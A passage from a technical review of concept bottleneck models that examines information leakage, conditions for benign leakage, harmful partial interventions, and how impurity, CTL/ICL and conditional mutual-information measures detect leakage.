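With concept labels alone, the model still failed on most unfamiliar pairs. Concepts can be accurate and still not match their names in the role they play in the decision. Even with both kinds of label, the rule scored only 0.69 on the unfamiliar pairs and varied widely between runs.

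The theory also reveals little about which part of the image a model uses to predict a concept. It averages the model's concepts over all images that share the same true values and compares the result with the true concepts, so the crown-based predictor for "curved beak" would count as correct on the four invented species.

### How often real datasets meet the conditions

Concepts in real datasets rarely vary as freely as those in the random card hands. Heidemann and colleagues gave the traffic signs 43 concepts, which form 903 pairs, but only 18 pairs occur in all four combinations (both present, both absent, and each present without the other). The bird data look better by this measure, since the researchers could compare 5,095 of the 6,216 pairs, and only 119 of those had correlations above 0.6. But each of the 200 species has fixed labels, so the data contain at most 200 combinations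 of the 112 attributes, and a network can still predict many attributes from groups of others.

Collecting more photographs won't always remove a correlation between concepts. Yellow bellies and yellow breasts tend to occur together in nature, so new photographs would tend to show them together too. Furby and colleagues allow for this by objecting only to unintended correlations, so someone has to decide, for each pair of concepts, whether the model should be able to use one as evidence for the other.

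The assumption that concepts determine the label is also hard to satisfy. PartImageNet clearly violates it, since the true parts identify the right class only 12% of the time. In a later version of their paper, Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of concepts may leave labels ambiguous, and say that extending the theory to such cases is technically difficult. Leakage can improve a model's accuracy most in these cases.

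### Independent concepts can still leak

Furby and colleagues checked their card models for leakage using the oracle impurity score, which compares how well each concept's score predicts the other concepts with how well the true values do. An impurity of 0 means the two match, and 1 means every concept's score can predict every other concept. The results were 0.21 for random hands, 0.19 for balanced hands and 0.26 for fixed hands. These differences are small compared with those in the heat maps, so reading a concept from the right card didn't reduce impurity much.

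The score for random hands is hard to interpret, however, because the impurity measure also counts missing information. The researchers tested those models on balanced hands, where some cards tend to occur together. A model trained on random hands would not be expected to reproduce that tendency, and this raises its impurity score. Raman and colleagues found lower values of 0.05 to 0.10 for scenes with two independent shapes, even in the deep networks that did badly on their adversarial test.

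Mahinpei and colleagues' task with three independent numbers is a clearer test. The concept labels were accurate and the three concepts together determined the task label, yet each jointly trained score still leaked information about the other two concepts. Varied data prevent a model from using one concept as a proxy for another, but joint training still rewards leakage.

In principle, Bortolotti and colleagues' theorem also rules out leakage. A model that meets its conditions and fits the data perfectly must give each concept a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which leaves no extra variation for the label predictor to use. In practice, training stops at probabilities such as 0.97 and 0.99, and the difference between them was enough for the model to tell cats from dogs.

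## The view that some leakage is harmless or needed

Accurate labels and varied data don't stop scores from leaking, so many researchers try to suppress leakage during training. Espinosa Zarlenga, the first author of the paper that introduced CEMs, thinks trying to remove all of it is a mistake. In a position paper for ICML 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with an incomplete concept set needs leakage to be accurate, and that leakage doesn't have to spoil interventions.

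### Missing concepts and mistaken concepts

A list of animal attributes that omits "scales" makes it hard to recognise reptiles. Labelling every useful attribute is expensive, and nobody can foresee all the concepts a later task will need. Generating the list with a foundation model doesn't remove the problem, because models built on such lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If the concepts lack something the label depends on, the label predictor must get it from elsewhere in the input or predict without it. Espinosa Zarlenga also assumes that users will not give up much accuracy for interpretability, and cites user studies in support.

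The main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 7 of the 28 attribute groups, which leaves 22 concepts. An independently trained model, which leaks little, identified the species 47.61% of the time. A leaky model with 500 extra unnamed scores and a new training loss reached 73.31%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.90% and 93.65%.

A figure in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) changes the interpretation of this apparent gain of 26 points from information that the 22 concepts lack. Marcou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the true values of 22 bird concepts chosen by the same procedure. They did the same for AwA2, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, using 9 of its 85 attributes.

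| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Hard model | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| CEM | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Standard network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

On the bird dataset, the 22 true concept values are enough to beat the standard network by 20 points. The hard model does badly mainly because it gets concepts wrong, and one wrong concept can turn one species' profile into another's. Leakage helps here largely by making up for those mistakes. The animal dataset supports the argument better. Its nine true concepts allow at most about 76% accuracy, so at least 15 points of the CEM's accuracy must come from other information in the photographs.

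*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above that of the best predictor using the true concepts. By that definition, the CEM leaks on the animals but not on the birds. Yet the leaky bird model in the position paper clearly uses information from outside the concepts, because after several corrections it is more accurate than the independent model is after all 22 corrections. Measuring accuracy before correction can therefore miss leakage when the model also makes many concept errors.

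### Two conditions for benign leakage

Almudévar and colleagues object to leakage because changing a score to correct its concept may also change whatever else the score encodes. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this depends on where the extra information is. Suppose that the representation of each concept, $\hat C_i$, splits into a part $\bar C_i$ that an intervention changes and a residual $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Write $R$ for all the residuals together, and let the subscript $-i$ mean "all concepts except $i$". Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

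$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

$$\text{Localization:}\quad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that the residual holds all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the concepts. Localization means that the information a concept adds to the prediction is only in the part of the model that a person can correct.

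For the four invented birds, leg colour supplies the half bit that the three concepts leave out, so a residual that stores leg colour is sufficient. Once the beak and breast are known, "red wing" still separates C from D, which adds half a bit on average. If the residual stores only leg colour, the model's wing score adds that same half bit, and localization holds. If the residual stored the species itself, the wing score would add nothing. The prediction might not change when a birder corrected the score, because the label predictor would already have that information from the residual.

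The leaky beak score also contains the missing half bit, but a correction overwrites the score and erases that information. In a CEM, the extra information can survive a correction because the corrected vector still comes from the image. The difference appears in the results on the nine-concept animal task, where jointly trained models with one number per concept started out more accurate than independent ones, then lost accuracy as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts.

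### A loss computed after every correction

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. It replaces all the concepts with their true values and measures the label loss that remains:

$$L_{\text{int}}=\sum_i L_Y\big(f(g(x_i\mid C:=c_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $g(x\mid C:=c)$ is the model's representation of $x$ after the corrections. If that representation consists of the true concepts and a residual, and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the label:

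$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C)$$

The data fix $H(Y\mid C)$, so lowering the loss means raising $I(Y;R\mid C)$ towards its maximum, $I(Y;X\mid C)$, at which sufficiency holds. But the derivation assumes that corrections are localized, so it can't show that training produces localization.

For that, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to find simple solutions before complex ones. During training, the label predictor keeps receiving the true value of "curved beak" in the same place. Learning to read it there is arguably simpler than encoding it again elsewhere and reading that. Espinosa Zarlenga presents this as a hypothesis, and the support for it is experimental.

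On the 22-concept bird task, correcting the concepts barely improved several leaky models or made them worse, including the model with 500 extra scores and a CEM trained without random corrections. With the new loss, they all responded well to corrections. Marcou and colleagues saw the same contrast in a related design with 500 extra variables. Correcting the concepts left species accuracy almost unchanged without such a loss, but raised it strongly with one. On the full list of 112 concepts, the leaky models responded to corrections even without the new loss, although the CEM trained without random corrections improved only slightly.

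One experiment used a network with no concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons near the output, assigned each a concept, and set each neuron to its concept's true value when computing the new loss. The network became correctable. Even before any correction, the neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.79%, where chance is 50%. This supports the simplicity argument, since nothing else in training pushed a neuron towards its concept. The corrections did supply the concept labels during training, though.

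In the comparison of weights described earlier, this loss also raised the leaky model's overlap with a non-leaky one from 2.01 to 4.31 of the top five, close to the 4.45 for two non-leaky models. Espinosa Zarlenga found the same pattern for other cut-offs. But a ranking of the largest weights is little evidence of how much 500 unnamed scores matter, since together they can outweigh five concepts even if each score has a small weight.

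The position paper's last defence is that a leaky model still partly explains its predictions, and that no model can do more with an incomplete concept set. This doesn't distinguish explaining a bird's species from explaining a model's decision. Suppose a hard model classifies a bird of species B as species A. It used only the beak, wing and breast concepts, so they explain its decision completely, even though they can't explain why the bird is a B. In a leaky model, they explain only part of the decision, and the user can't tell how large a part.

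### A true concept that makes the prediction worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, show that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. They prove that a correction can raise the expected loss by any amount even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to holding.

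Their proof builds an example from three random bits. $C$ is the true concept and $U$ is something relevant that the concept list omits, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. $E$ is 1 with a small probability $p$, and marks the cases where the model gets the concept wrong. The symbol $\oplus$ gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The label, the concept score, the residual and the label predictor are

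$$Y=C+bU,\qquad \hat C=C\oplus E,\qquad Z=\hat C\oplus U,\qquad f(\hat c,z)=\hat c+b(\hat c\oplus z)$$

where $b$ is any number above 1. The residual holds the omitted factor in scrambled form, and the concept score is the key that unscrambles it. A wrong score still works as a key, because the model used that same wrong score to do the scrambling. Replacing it with the true value breaks the match. With $b=10$ and both $C$ and $U$ equal to 1, the true label is 11:

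| Case | Concept score | Residual | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gets the concept right | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Model gets the concept wrong | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Someone corrects the wrong concept | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correction turns an error of 1 into an error of 10. On average, the squared loss rises from $p$ to $b^2p$, so if the model gets 1% of concepts wrong, it goes from 0.01 to 1. Both sides of the localization condition equal one bit. Sufficiency falls short by the entropy of the errors,

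$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is about 0.08 bits at 1% and shrinks to zero with $p$. Localization fails to exclude the example because it compares amounts of information. The score adds one bit, just as the true concept would, but the label predictor also uses that bit to decode something else.

The word "any" in the theorem depends on the choice of loss. The label is a number, and increasing $b$ increases the loss from each mistake. But the share of wrong predictions is $p$ both before and after the correction, so a classifier scored on how often it predicts the right species would do equally well in both cases.

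The result is stronger if the residual also records $E$, a small change that the paper does not make. Both conditions then hold exactly, and the best label predictor, $(\hat c\oplus e)+b(\hat c\oplus z)$, gets every label right, even when the concept is wrong. If someone then corrects the concept wherever it is wrong, the label predictor still flips it and gets the label wrong in each of those cases, so the label error rate rises from 0 to $p$.

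Neither version looks much like a trained network, since both models have enough information to predict the concept correctly. Both would also score badly on $L_{\text{int}}$, which directly measures the loss after correction. The position paper had already said that benign leakage can't by itself make a model correctable, because correctability also depends on how the label predictor uses its inputs. The theorem makes this caveat precise by showing that the two conditions don't guarantee correctability, but it leaves open whether the training method works.

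### Correcting only some of the concepts

$L_{\text{int}}$ covers only the case in which a person corrects every concept, but a radiologist or birder with a hundred concepts to check will usually correct just a few. Suppose a model mistakes species D for species A and scores the bird as having a curved beak, a red wing and an unspotted breast. If a birder corrects only the breast, the label predictor receives a curved beak and a spotted breast. No species has both, so that combination never appears in training on true concepts.

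Verghese and colleagues write $\mathcal R_S$ for the average label loss after someone corrects the concepts in a set $S$, and define the harm of those corrections as $\mathcal R_S-\mathcal R_\varnothing$, the rise from the uncorrected loss. Their "monotonic" loss penalises every single correction that makes a prediction worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\big[\max(\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S,\;0)\big]$$

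Here $\ell_S$ is the loss on one example after the corrections in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Both $S$ and $i$ are sampled at random during training. The researchers prevent this penalty from changing the concept scores, so that the model can't reduce the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately.

They first trained 10,500 small models on artificial data with five listed concepts and up to 15 unlisted ones, and tried correcting the five listed concepts in all 120 possible orders. Without either loss, 84% of the orders included a point where the model did worse than with no correction. This happened more often when the label depended more on unlisted concepts. $L_{\text{int}}$ mainly reduced the harm after all five corrections, while $L_{\text{mono}}$ mainly reduced the harm at the intermediate steps.

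The bird experiment used 80 lists of 50 attributes and tested each model on 512 random correction orders. Without $L_{\text{int}}$ or $L_{\text{mono}}$, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With $L_{\text{int}}$ alone, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still included a harmful state, and the largest rise averaged 0.0054. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ reduced these last two figures to 51.4% and 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

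These effects are small. A rise of 0.0054 in this loss lowers the typical probability given to the right species by about half a percent of its value. The 91.2% counts any rise above one hundred-millionth. Because the figures are averages over all test photographs, they can hide larger harms to some photographs that are offset by gains on others.

The benefit of the corrections was just as small. Supplying 50 true values lowered the loss by only 0.0019, whereas Marcou and colleagues raised species accuracy from 68% to over 90% by correcting 22. The labels probably explain much of the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga and Marcou and colleagues used class-level labels, which nearly identify the species. Verghese and colleagues used the crowdworkers' marks for each photograph, and they estimated that each list of 50 left 60% to 86% of the uncertainty about the species unresolved. The large gains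 from corrections in the position paper therefore come partly from how much each correction reveals about the species.

### Less harm, but also less help

A model can avoid harmful corrections if its predictions don't respond to corrections. It can also appear to avoid them by starting out worse, because harm is measured as a rise from the model's own uncorrected loss. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, checked for both by repeating the bird experiment with 80 new lists. In all 80, the monotonic loss again reduced the largest partial harm but raised the average label loss before, during and after the corrections.

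Before any correction, the loss of the monotonic models was 0.0111 higher than that of models trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ alone. At the most harmful points, it was 0.0069 higher. The difference of 0.0042 counts as a reduction in harm, although the monotonic models' predictions were worse in both cases. After Lai and colleagues adjusted the models' overall confidence, the gap at the most harmful points disappeared, but the monotonic models still had a higher loss before any correction.

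They also froze the starting predictions and trained only the response to corrections. The monotonic penalty then left 8.5% of the harm from single corrections and 9.3% of the benefit. In another test, they scaled down the responses of the models trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ alone, typically to about an eighth of their original size. This matched the monotonic models' largest partial harm at a lower loss. The monotonic models' one remaining advantage was that fewer of their orders included a harmful state (45%, compared with 61% for the scaled-down models).

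A different method, which trains on the worst possible set of corrections, showed the same trade-off on breast-ultrasound images. In all 21 comparisons from a shared starting prediction, the benefit it gave up was larger than the harm it removed. Those models predicted their concepts poorly, so the balance might differ with more accurate models. On the bird images, the reduction in harm that Verghese and colleagues measured is real and reproducible, but most of it doesn't come from making better use of what the expert says.

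### Whether a correctable concept means its name

Experiments show that leakage does not always spoil interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga has built leaky models that respond well to them. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage scores strongly predict how models behave under intervention, but this is a tendency across models, so it allows exceptions, and a special training loss could plausibly produce them. Nobody has yet found a property of the concept scores alone that guarantees safe corrections.

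A good response to corrections is still weak evidence that a concept score represents the concept it is named after, because a correction discards the score the model computed. The network with no concept loss could be corrected even though its neurons predicted their concepts much less well than a normal concept predictor does. The model proposed in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) gains more from correct interventions and loses more from incorrect ones, which the paper appropriately describes as "responsiveness rather than leakage".

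Sufficiency and localization, the two conditions for benign leakage, concern information about labels and concepts, regardless of which part of the image it came from. A model can therefore meet both without using the feature that a concept names. For example, suppose the predictor that reads "curved beak" from a yellow crown is given a residual that stores leg colour. On the four invented species, this model meets both conditions exactly and responds perfectly to corrections without ever using the beak.

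The position paper sets shortcut learning aside as a general problem of deep networks. This is fair as a defence of leakage, since a model can use a proxy without leaking, but less satisfactory as a defence of the concepts. When an ordinary network relies on a yellow crown, its output doesn't mention beaks, whereas a concept bottleneck model shows its user a score labelled "curved beak".

Sufficiency also directly rewards shortcuts, because it requires the residual to hold everything in the input that helps predict the label. If gulls always appear over water in a set of photographs, that includes the water. The residual is unnamed, so someone inspecting the concepts wouldn't notice the shortcut, and corrections leave the residual in place by design. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had already described a related problem in 2025, which they called leakage poisoning. Even after they corrected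 every concept, CEMs remained clearly less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones, because the noise had also corrupted the information that bypassed the corrections. They concluded that there is a trade-off between a model's ability to cope with missing concepts and the reliability of corrections on unfamiliar inputs.

Verghese and colleagues suggest that corrections do harm when the label predictor relies on coincidences between the residual and the concept predictor's mistakes. They describe this as consistent with shortcut learning.

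## How the failures are detected

The disagreement about these models is partly a disagreement about evidence. Those who trust human labels point to concept accuracy, while critics measure the information in the scores or alter the image. Espinosa Zarlenga looks at how a model responds to corrections. Even in a tiny invented case, these tests can give opposite results. Suppose a concept is present in half of all inputs, and a yes-or-no label is 1 in half of them, independently of the concept. A model scores the concept as follows, and the four rows are equally common:

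| True concept | Label | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Present | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Absent | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Absent | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Concept accuracy is 100%, because the rounded score always equals the true concept. The true concept provides 0 bits of information about the label, but the unrounded score leaks 1 bit, which determines the label completely, and rounding removes this leak.

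A flexible label predictor can use this score to get every label right. A linear one has a single cut-off, so it can get at most 75% right, for example by answering 1 whenever the score is above 0.85. The information in a score therefore limits how much a label predictor can exploit, but doesn't show how much it does exploit. Replacing the score with the true concept lowers either predictor's accuracy to 50%.

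### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, turned an informal test by Mahinpei and colleagues into the oracle impurity score, which Furby and colleagues later used on their card models. Calculating it takes three steps:

1. For every pair of concepts $i$ and $j$, train a small helper network to predict the true value of $j$ from the score for $i$. Record its AUC on held-out data as $\pi_{ij}(\hat C)$.
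2. Do the same with the true value of $i$ in place of its score, which gives $\pi_{ij}(C)$.
3. Combine the differences over all $k$ concepts:

$$\text{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\pi_{ij}(\hat C)-\pi_{ij}(C)\big)^2}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. The comparison with true values matters because real concepts are correlated, so even a pure "black wing" score should help predict a black back. The method is laborious for long lists of concepts. For example, the 112 bird concepts require 12,544 helper networks for the scores alone.

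Information about a concept can also be spread over several scores. The "niche impurity score" tests for this by setting aside all scores whose correlation with a concept exceeds a threshold $\beta$, then predicting the concept from the rest. If $a_i(\beta)$ is the AUC of that prediction for concept $i$,

$$\text{NIS}=\int_0^1 \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i(\beta)\,d\beta$$

A value of 0.5 means the remaining scores predict no better than chance. This measure has no baseline computed from the true concepts, so ordinary correlations between concepts can raise it.

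The researchers constructed two sets of scores for five correlated concepts to validate both measures. In the pure set, each score was random, between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure set, they divided each range into 16 narrow bands, one for every combination of the other four concepts, so any single score showed which of the five concepts were present.

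| Measure | Pure scores | Impure scores |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity (lower is better) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Niche impurity (lower is better) | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The mutual information gap, an older measure from research on disentangled representations, did not distinguish the two sets. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspected that it was sensitive to how they had estimated mutual information. They had used a histogram with 20 bins, each 0.05 wide over a range from 0 to 1. All the "present" scores therefore fall into one bin and all the "absent" scores into another, which discards the variation that contained the impurity.

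The oracle impurity score also underestimated the difference. Given the correlations that the researchers built in, one true concept predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58, while an impure score makes an AUC of 1 possible. With 20 pairs of different concepts, the ideal result is

$$\frac25\sqrt{20\times 0.42^2}\approx 0.75$$

The measured value was 0.23, so the helper networks evidently failed to decode most of the narrow bands. In a separate check on generated images, the results levelled off once the helper networks had 32 hidden units. But a stable result can still be too low, and a low impurity score may only mean that the helper networks missed information that was there.

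The evidence on interventions comes from two pairs of models trained on simple generated shapes. In the first pair, one model passed concept probabilities to its label predictor and the other passed logits, and their accuracy was similar. Correcting randomly chosen concepts made the probability model more accurate and the logit model less accurate, and the logit model had higher impurity on both measures. Because these models also needed different correction methods, the researchers then compared two logit models whose label predictors differed in size. The one with the smaller label predictor got worse after corrections and had higher impurity. Both comparisons support the measures, but two pairs are too few to establish how accurately an impurity score predicts a new model's response to corrections.

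Researchers still rely on these scores. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, uses both to assess leakage. But neither score directly measures information about the label. The invented model at the start of this section has only one concept, so its oracle impurity is 0 despite complete leakage.

### Scores for label leakage and interconcept leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure label information directly. They take the information that the score for concept $i$ gives about the label, $I(\hat C_i;Y)$, and subtract the information that the true concept gives, $I(C_i;Y)$. If the difference $\Delta_i$ is positive, dividing it by $H(Y)$, the total uncertainty about the label, gives the concepts-task leakage score (CTL):

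$$\text{CTL}_i=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_i)}{H(Y)}$$ The invented model scores $(1-0)/1=1$, the maximum. For a whole model, one can average the score over its concepts.

Their second measure, the interconcept leakage score (ICL), concerns information about other concepts. In the form that *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives, it starts from the information that two scores share, $I(\hat C_i;\hat C_j)$, and subtracts what the two true concepts share, $I(C_i;C_j)$. It then scales the difference $\Delta_{ij}$, if positive, by the uncertainty in the two scores:

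$$\text{ICL}_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{ij})}{\sqrt{H(\hat C_i)\,H(\hat C_j)}},\qquad i\neq j$$

Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of interconcept leakage makes sense only if it refers to two different concepts, which is also how the position paper's diagram depicts it. With the same index throughout, the condition would be $I(\hat C_i;C_i)>I(C_i;C_i)$, which can never hold because the right-hand side equals $H(C_i)$, all the information there is about the concept.

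A small CTL can mean a lot of leakage. For 200 equally common bird species, $H(Y)$ is 7.6 bits, so a score that leaks one bit has a CTL of only 0.13. If the average CTL over 112 concepts is 0.02, each score leaks about 0.15 bits on average. If the scores all leaked different information, the total would be 17 bits, more than twice the 7.6 bits needed to identify the species.

To calculate either score, researchers must estimate the mutual information of a continuous quantity from a limited sample. The histogram problem can arise here too. In the invented case, four equal bins between 0 and 1 would group 0.8 with 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.2, so the estimated leakage would be zero.

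Parisini and colleagues validated their scores against interventions more thoroughly than anyone had validated the impurity scores. They report that CTL and ICL predict the response to corrections better than existing alternatives do. The correlations, described earlier, were 0.72 for birds and 0.49 for skin lesions. If these are ordinary linear correlations, leakage accounts for about half of the variation in how bird models respond to corrections, and about a quarter for skin-lesion models. The scores are therefore useful for comparing training methods, but not enough to certify that corrections to a particular model are safe.

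### What increases leakage

The measures agree fairly well about causes. Parisini and colleagues identify causes that include the weak concept loss and the logits discussed earlier. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found higher impurity in logit models, although the niche score did not show it on one of their datasets.

When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made either part of a model smaller, impurity rose and concept accuracy fell. Shrinking the concept predictor had the larger effect. They suggest that a network with too little capacity has to use its concept scores to carry other information.

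Coincidences in the training data can have the same result. In one experiment, 75% of the training images had a background shade that matched their class. On images with plain backgrounds, the model still predicted the concepts well but often got the label wrong, even though the concepts fully determine the label. Its impurity scores were higher than those of a model trained on plain backgrounds, probably because its concept scores also encoded the background.

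An incomplete concept list is another likely cause of leakage. Alshami and colleagues found more label leakage in soft models on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, where many classes share a few coarse parts, than on the bird images. They suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limits leakage. This may be true in practice, but the invented case is a counterexample.

CEMs carry label information by design, so that a concept's vector can supply details the concepts leave out, such as leg colour. Parisini and colleagues found that CEMs also have interconcept leakage, but supplying a missing detail doesn't require the beak vector to contain more information about the wings than the true beak concept does.

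### Information that the whole concept list cannot explain

CTL examines one concept at a time. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* instead asks how much all the scores together reveal about the label once every true concept is known:

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid \hat C,C)$$

The researchers estimate leakage with two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true concepts and the model's concept scores. After adjusting the classifiers' confidence to match their accuracy, the researchers calculate each one's average logarithmic loss. The difference between the two losses is the estimated leakage.

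Neither classifier will be perfect. If their losses exceed the true uncertainties by $\varepsilon_C$ and $\varepsilon_{\hat C,C}$, then

$$\text{estimate}=I(Y;\hat C\mid C)+\varepsilon_C-\varepsilon_{\hat C,C}$$

The classifier that also receives the scores has more inputs and so a harder learning problem, which can increase its excess loss and make the estimate too low. The estimate can even be negative, which is impossible for the true amount of information. Random forests often gave negative estimates. Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) gave the most reliable results, followed by a small neural network and then random forests.

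The researchers validated the method on artificial data with 500 or 2,500 input features. The true concepts depended on some of the features, and the researchers added information from the others to the scores as leakage. They varied the number of leaked features over 30 levels. The estimates generally fell as leakage fell, most clearly with XGBoost and little noise. This shows that the method can rank models by leakage, but not that its values are correct in bits. The scores also did not come from a trained concept predictor. In a preliminary test with jointly trained models, estimated leakage fell as the weight on the concept loss rose, in line with Parisini and colleagues. The paper reports no test against interventions.

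It does suggest a way to make the estimates comparable between tasks, by dividing by the most that could leak:

$$\frac{I(Y;\hat C\mid C)}{I(Y;X\mid C)}$$

A value of 1 means that the scores contain all the information about the label that the concept list omits. This is the worst possible result for someone who wants a strict bottleneck, but for Espinosa Zarlenga it meets the sufficiency condition, provided the information is in a residual that corrections don't change. Even a perfect measurement of leakage would therefore not settle whether the leakage is a fault.

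### Three models on which the measures disagree

The measures can disagree even without estimation error, because they define leakage differently. Suppose three models each have two independent concepts, both present in half of all inputs. All three models predict both concepts with perfect accuracy, but some of their scores vary in the way described at the start:

- **Label code:** The label is unrelated to either concept. The higher value of the first score marks label 1, and the second score is exactly 0 or 1.
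- **Concept code:** The label equals the second concept. The higher value of the first score marks the presence of the second concept, and the second score is exactly 0 or 1.
- **Split code:** The label is unrelated to either concept. Each score's higher value marks a different unlisted feature, and the label is 1 when exactly one of these two features is present.

| Model | Oracle impurity | Average CTL | ICL | $I(Y;\hat C\mid C)$ |
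|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label code | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Concept code | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 bits |
| Split code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the split-code model, neither score alone contains any information about the label, but together they determine it. Only the last measure detects this, but it does not detect the concept code, because the first score contains no information about the label beyond what is already in the list of true concepts. The concept code would still mislead a user, since the label predictor could take all its information from the first score, whose named concept has nothing to do with the label.

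The right measure therefore depends on the claim being tested. Testing whether a model decides using only its listed concepts requires the conditional measure in the last column. Testing whether an individual score represents only the concept it is named after requires the measures that examine scores separately or in pairs.

None of the four measures detects a pure proxy, such as the crown-based predictor for "curved beak". This is also why Raman and colleagues found low impurity even in networks that did badly on their locality test, since both impurity scores compare a model's outputs with true concepts on unaltered images.

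### Leakage and grounding in the same models

Alshami and colleagues tested six designs for both kinds of failure. By CTL, the three hard designs hardly leaked at all. But when the researchers measured how much of each heat map fell on the right part, the hard models did no better overall than the soft ones. On the birds, the results also depended heavily on how they made the heat maps:

| Model | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
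|---|---|---|---|
| Standard soft model | 28% | 65% | 22% |
| CEM | 40% | 68% | 29% |
| MCBM | 26% | 53% | 29% |
| Autoregressive hard model | 38% | 65% | 27% |

Almudévar and colleagues proposed MCBM, a design meant to keep each representation to its own concept. It ranked last of the six designs by Grad-CAM but tied for first by input × gradient. A ranking by one type of heat map may therefore depend more on the heat map than on the models.

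Alshami and colleagues also used SUB, a set of synthetic bird images in which one attribute of a species is replaced by another. The relevant part stays visible but changes, which comes close to the test that masking studies lacked. The six designs detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and recognised that the old one was gone in 50% to 61%. The hard models, which round their concept scores, detected 31% to 34% of the new attributes, so rounding doesn't make the scores depend on the visible part. Alshami and colleagues infer that the models had memorised the list of concepts for each species. But the models had trained on real photographs, so the synthetic images may account for some of the errors.

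The researchers combine three results into an "intervention risk", the sum of CTL, the share of the heat map outside the right part, and a penalty for concepts that several scores predict about equally well. They call it a heuristic and plot it against label accuracy, which doesn't show whether it predicts harm from actual corrections. The sum also doesn't show which failure a model has, and its value changes with the type of heat map.

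### Tests that replace or scramble the concepts

A direct test for leakage is to replace all the predicted concepts with the true ones and see whether label accuracy drops. Park used this test and found no sign of leakage in the latent class model, but strong leakage in a label-free model, whose label predictor gets class information from continuous scores. A drop in accuracy suggests leakage, but a rise doesn't rule it out. If the true concepts correct the label on 10% of images but remove leaked information needed to get the label right on another 5%, accuracy still rises by five points.

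Park's other test retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels keep their overall frequencies but carry no information about the image or its class, so if the model still predicts the class better than chance, its scores must carry class information that did not come from the labels. This shows how much a design can leak, though a model trained on the real labels might leak less.

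For models with a side channel, *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) argues that interventions are a more reliable test than mutual information. Besides correcting the concepts, researchers can give the model wrong ones or disrupt the side channel. If the concept list is complete and the side channel doesn't duplicate it, wrong concepts should reduce accuracy to near chance, and disrupting the side channel should make little difference. If the model stays accurate with wrong concepts, it must be getting the correct concept information from the side channel. These predictions are much less clear for incomplete lists, where the side channel is supposed to affect the output.

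Correcting all the concepts at once can also hide the partial harm that Verghese and colleagues measured, so a test should include the small sets of corrections a user would realistically make.

### What each test can show

| Test | What it can reveal | What it does not reveal | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Scores that disagree with human labels | Leakage, and proxies that also hold in the test set | Concepts |
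| One-concept test | Label leakage that a training method permits | Proxies, and leakage in a model trained on all concepts | Concepts and final labels |
| Probes | Specific extra information in the scores | Proxies, information the probe can't decode, and whether the model uses what it finds | Whatever the probe predicts, plus true concepts as a baseline |
| Leakage scores | Extra information about the label or other concepts | Proxies that leave scores equal to the true concept, and whether leakage does harm | Concepts, plus final labels for label leakage |
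| Masking | Dependence on the wrong part | Leakage from the right part, and whether a model uses the right part when it is visible | Locations of parts |
| Saliency maps | Possible dependence on the wrong part | Leakage, and whether removing the highlighted part would change the score | Locations of parts |
| Interventions | Leakage that corrections disrupt, and concepts that don't affect the label as expected | How the model computed its scores, and leakage that survives corrections | True concepts and final labels |

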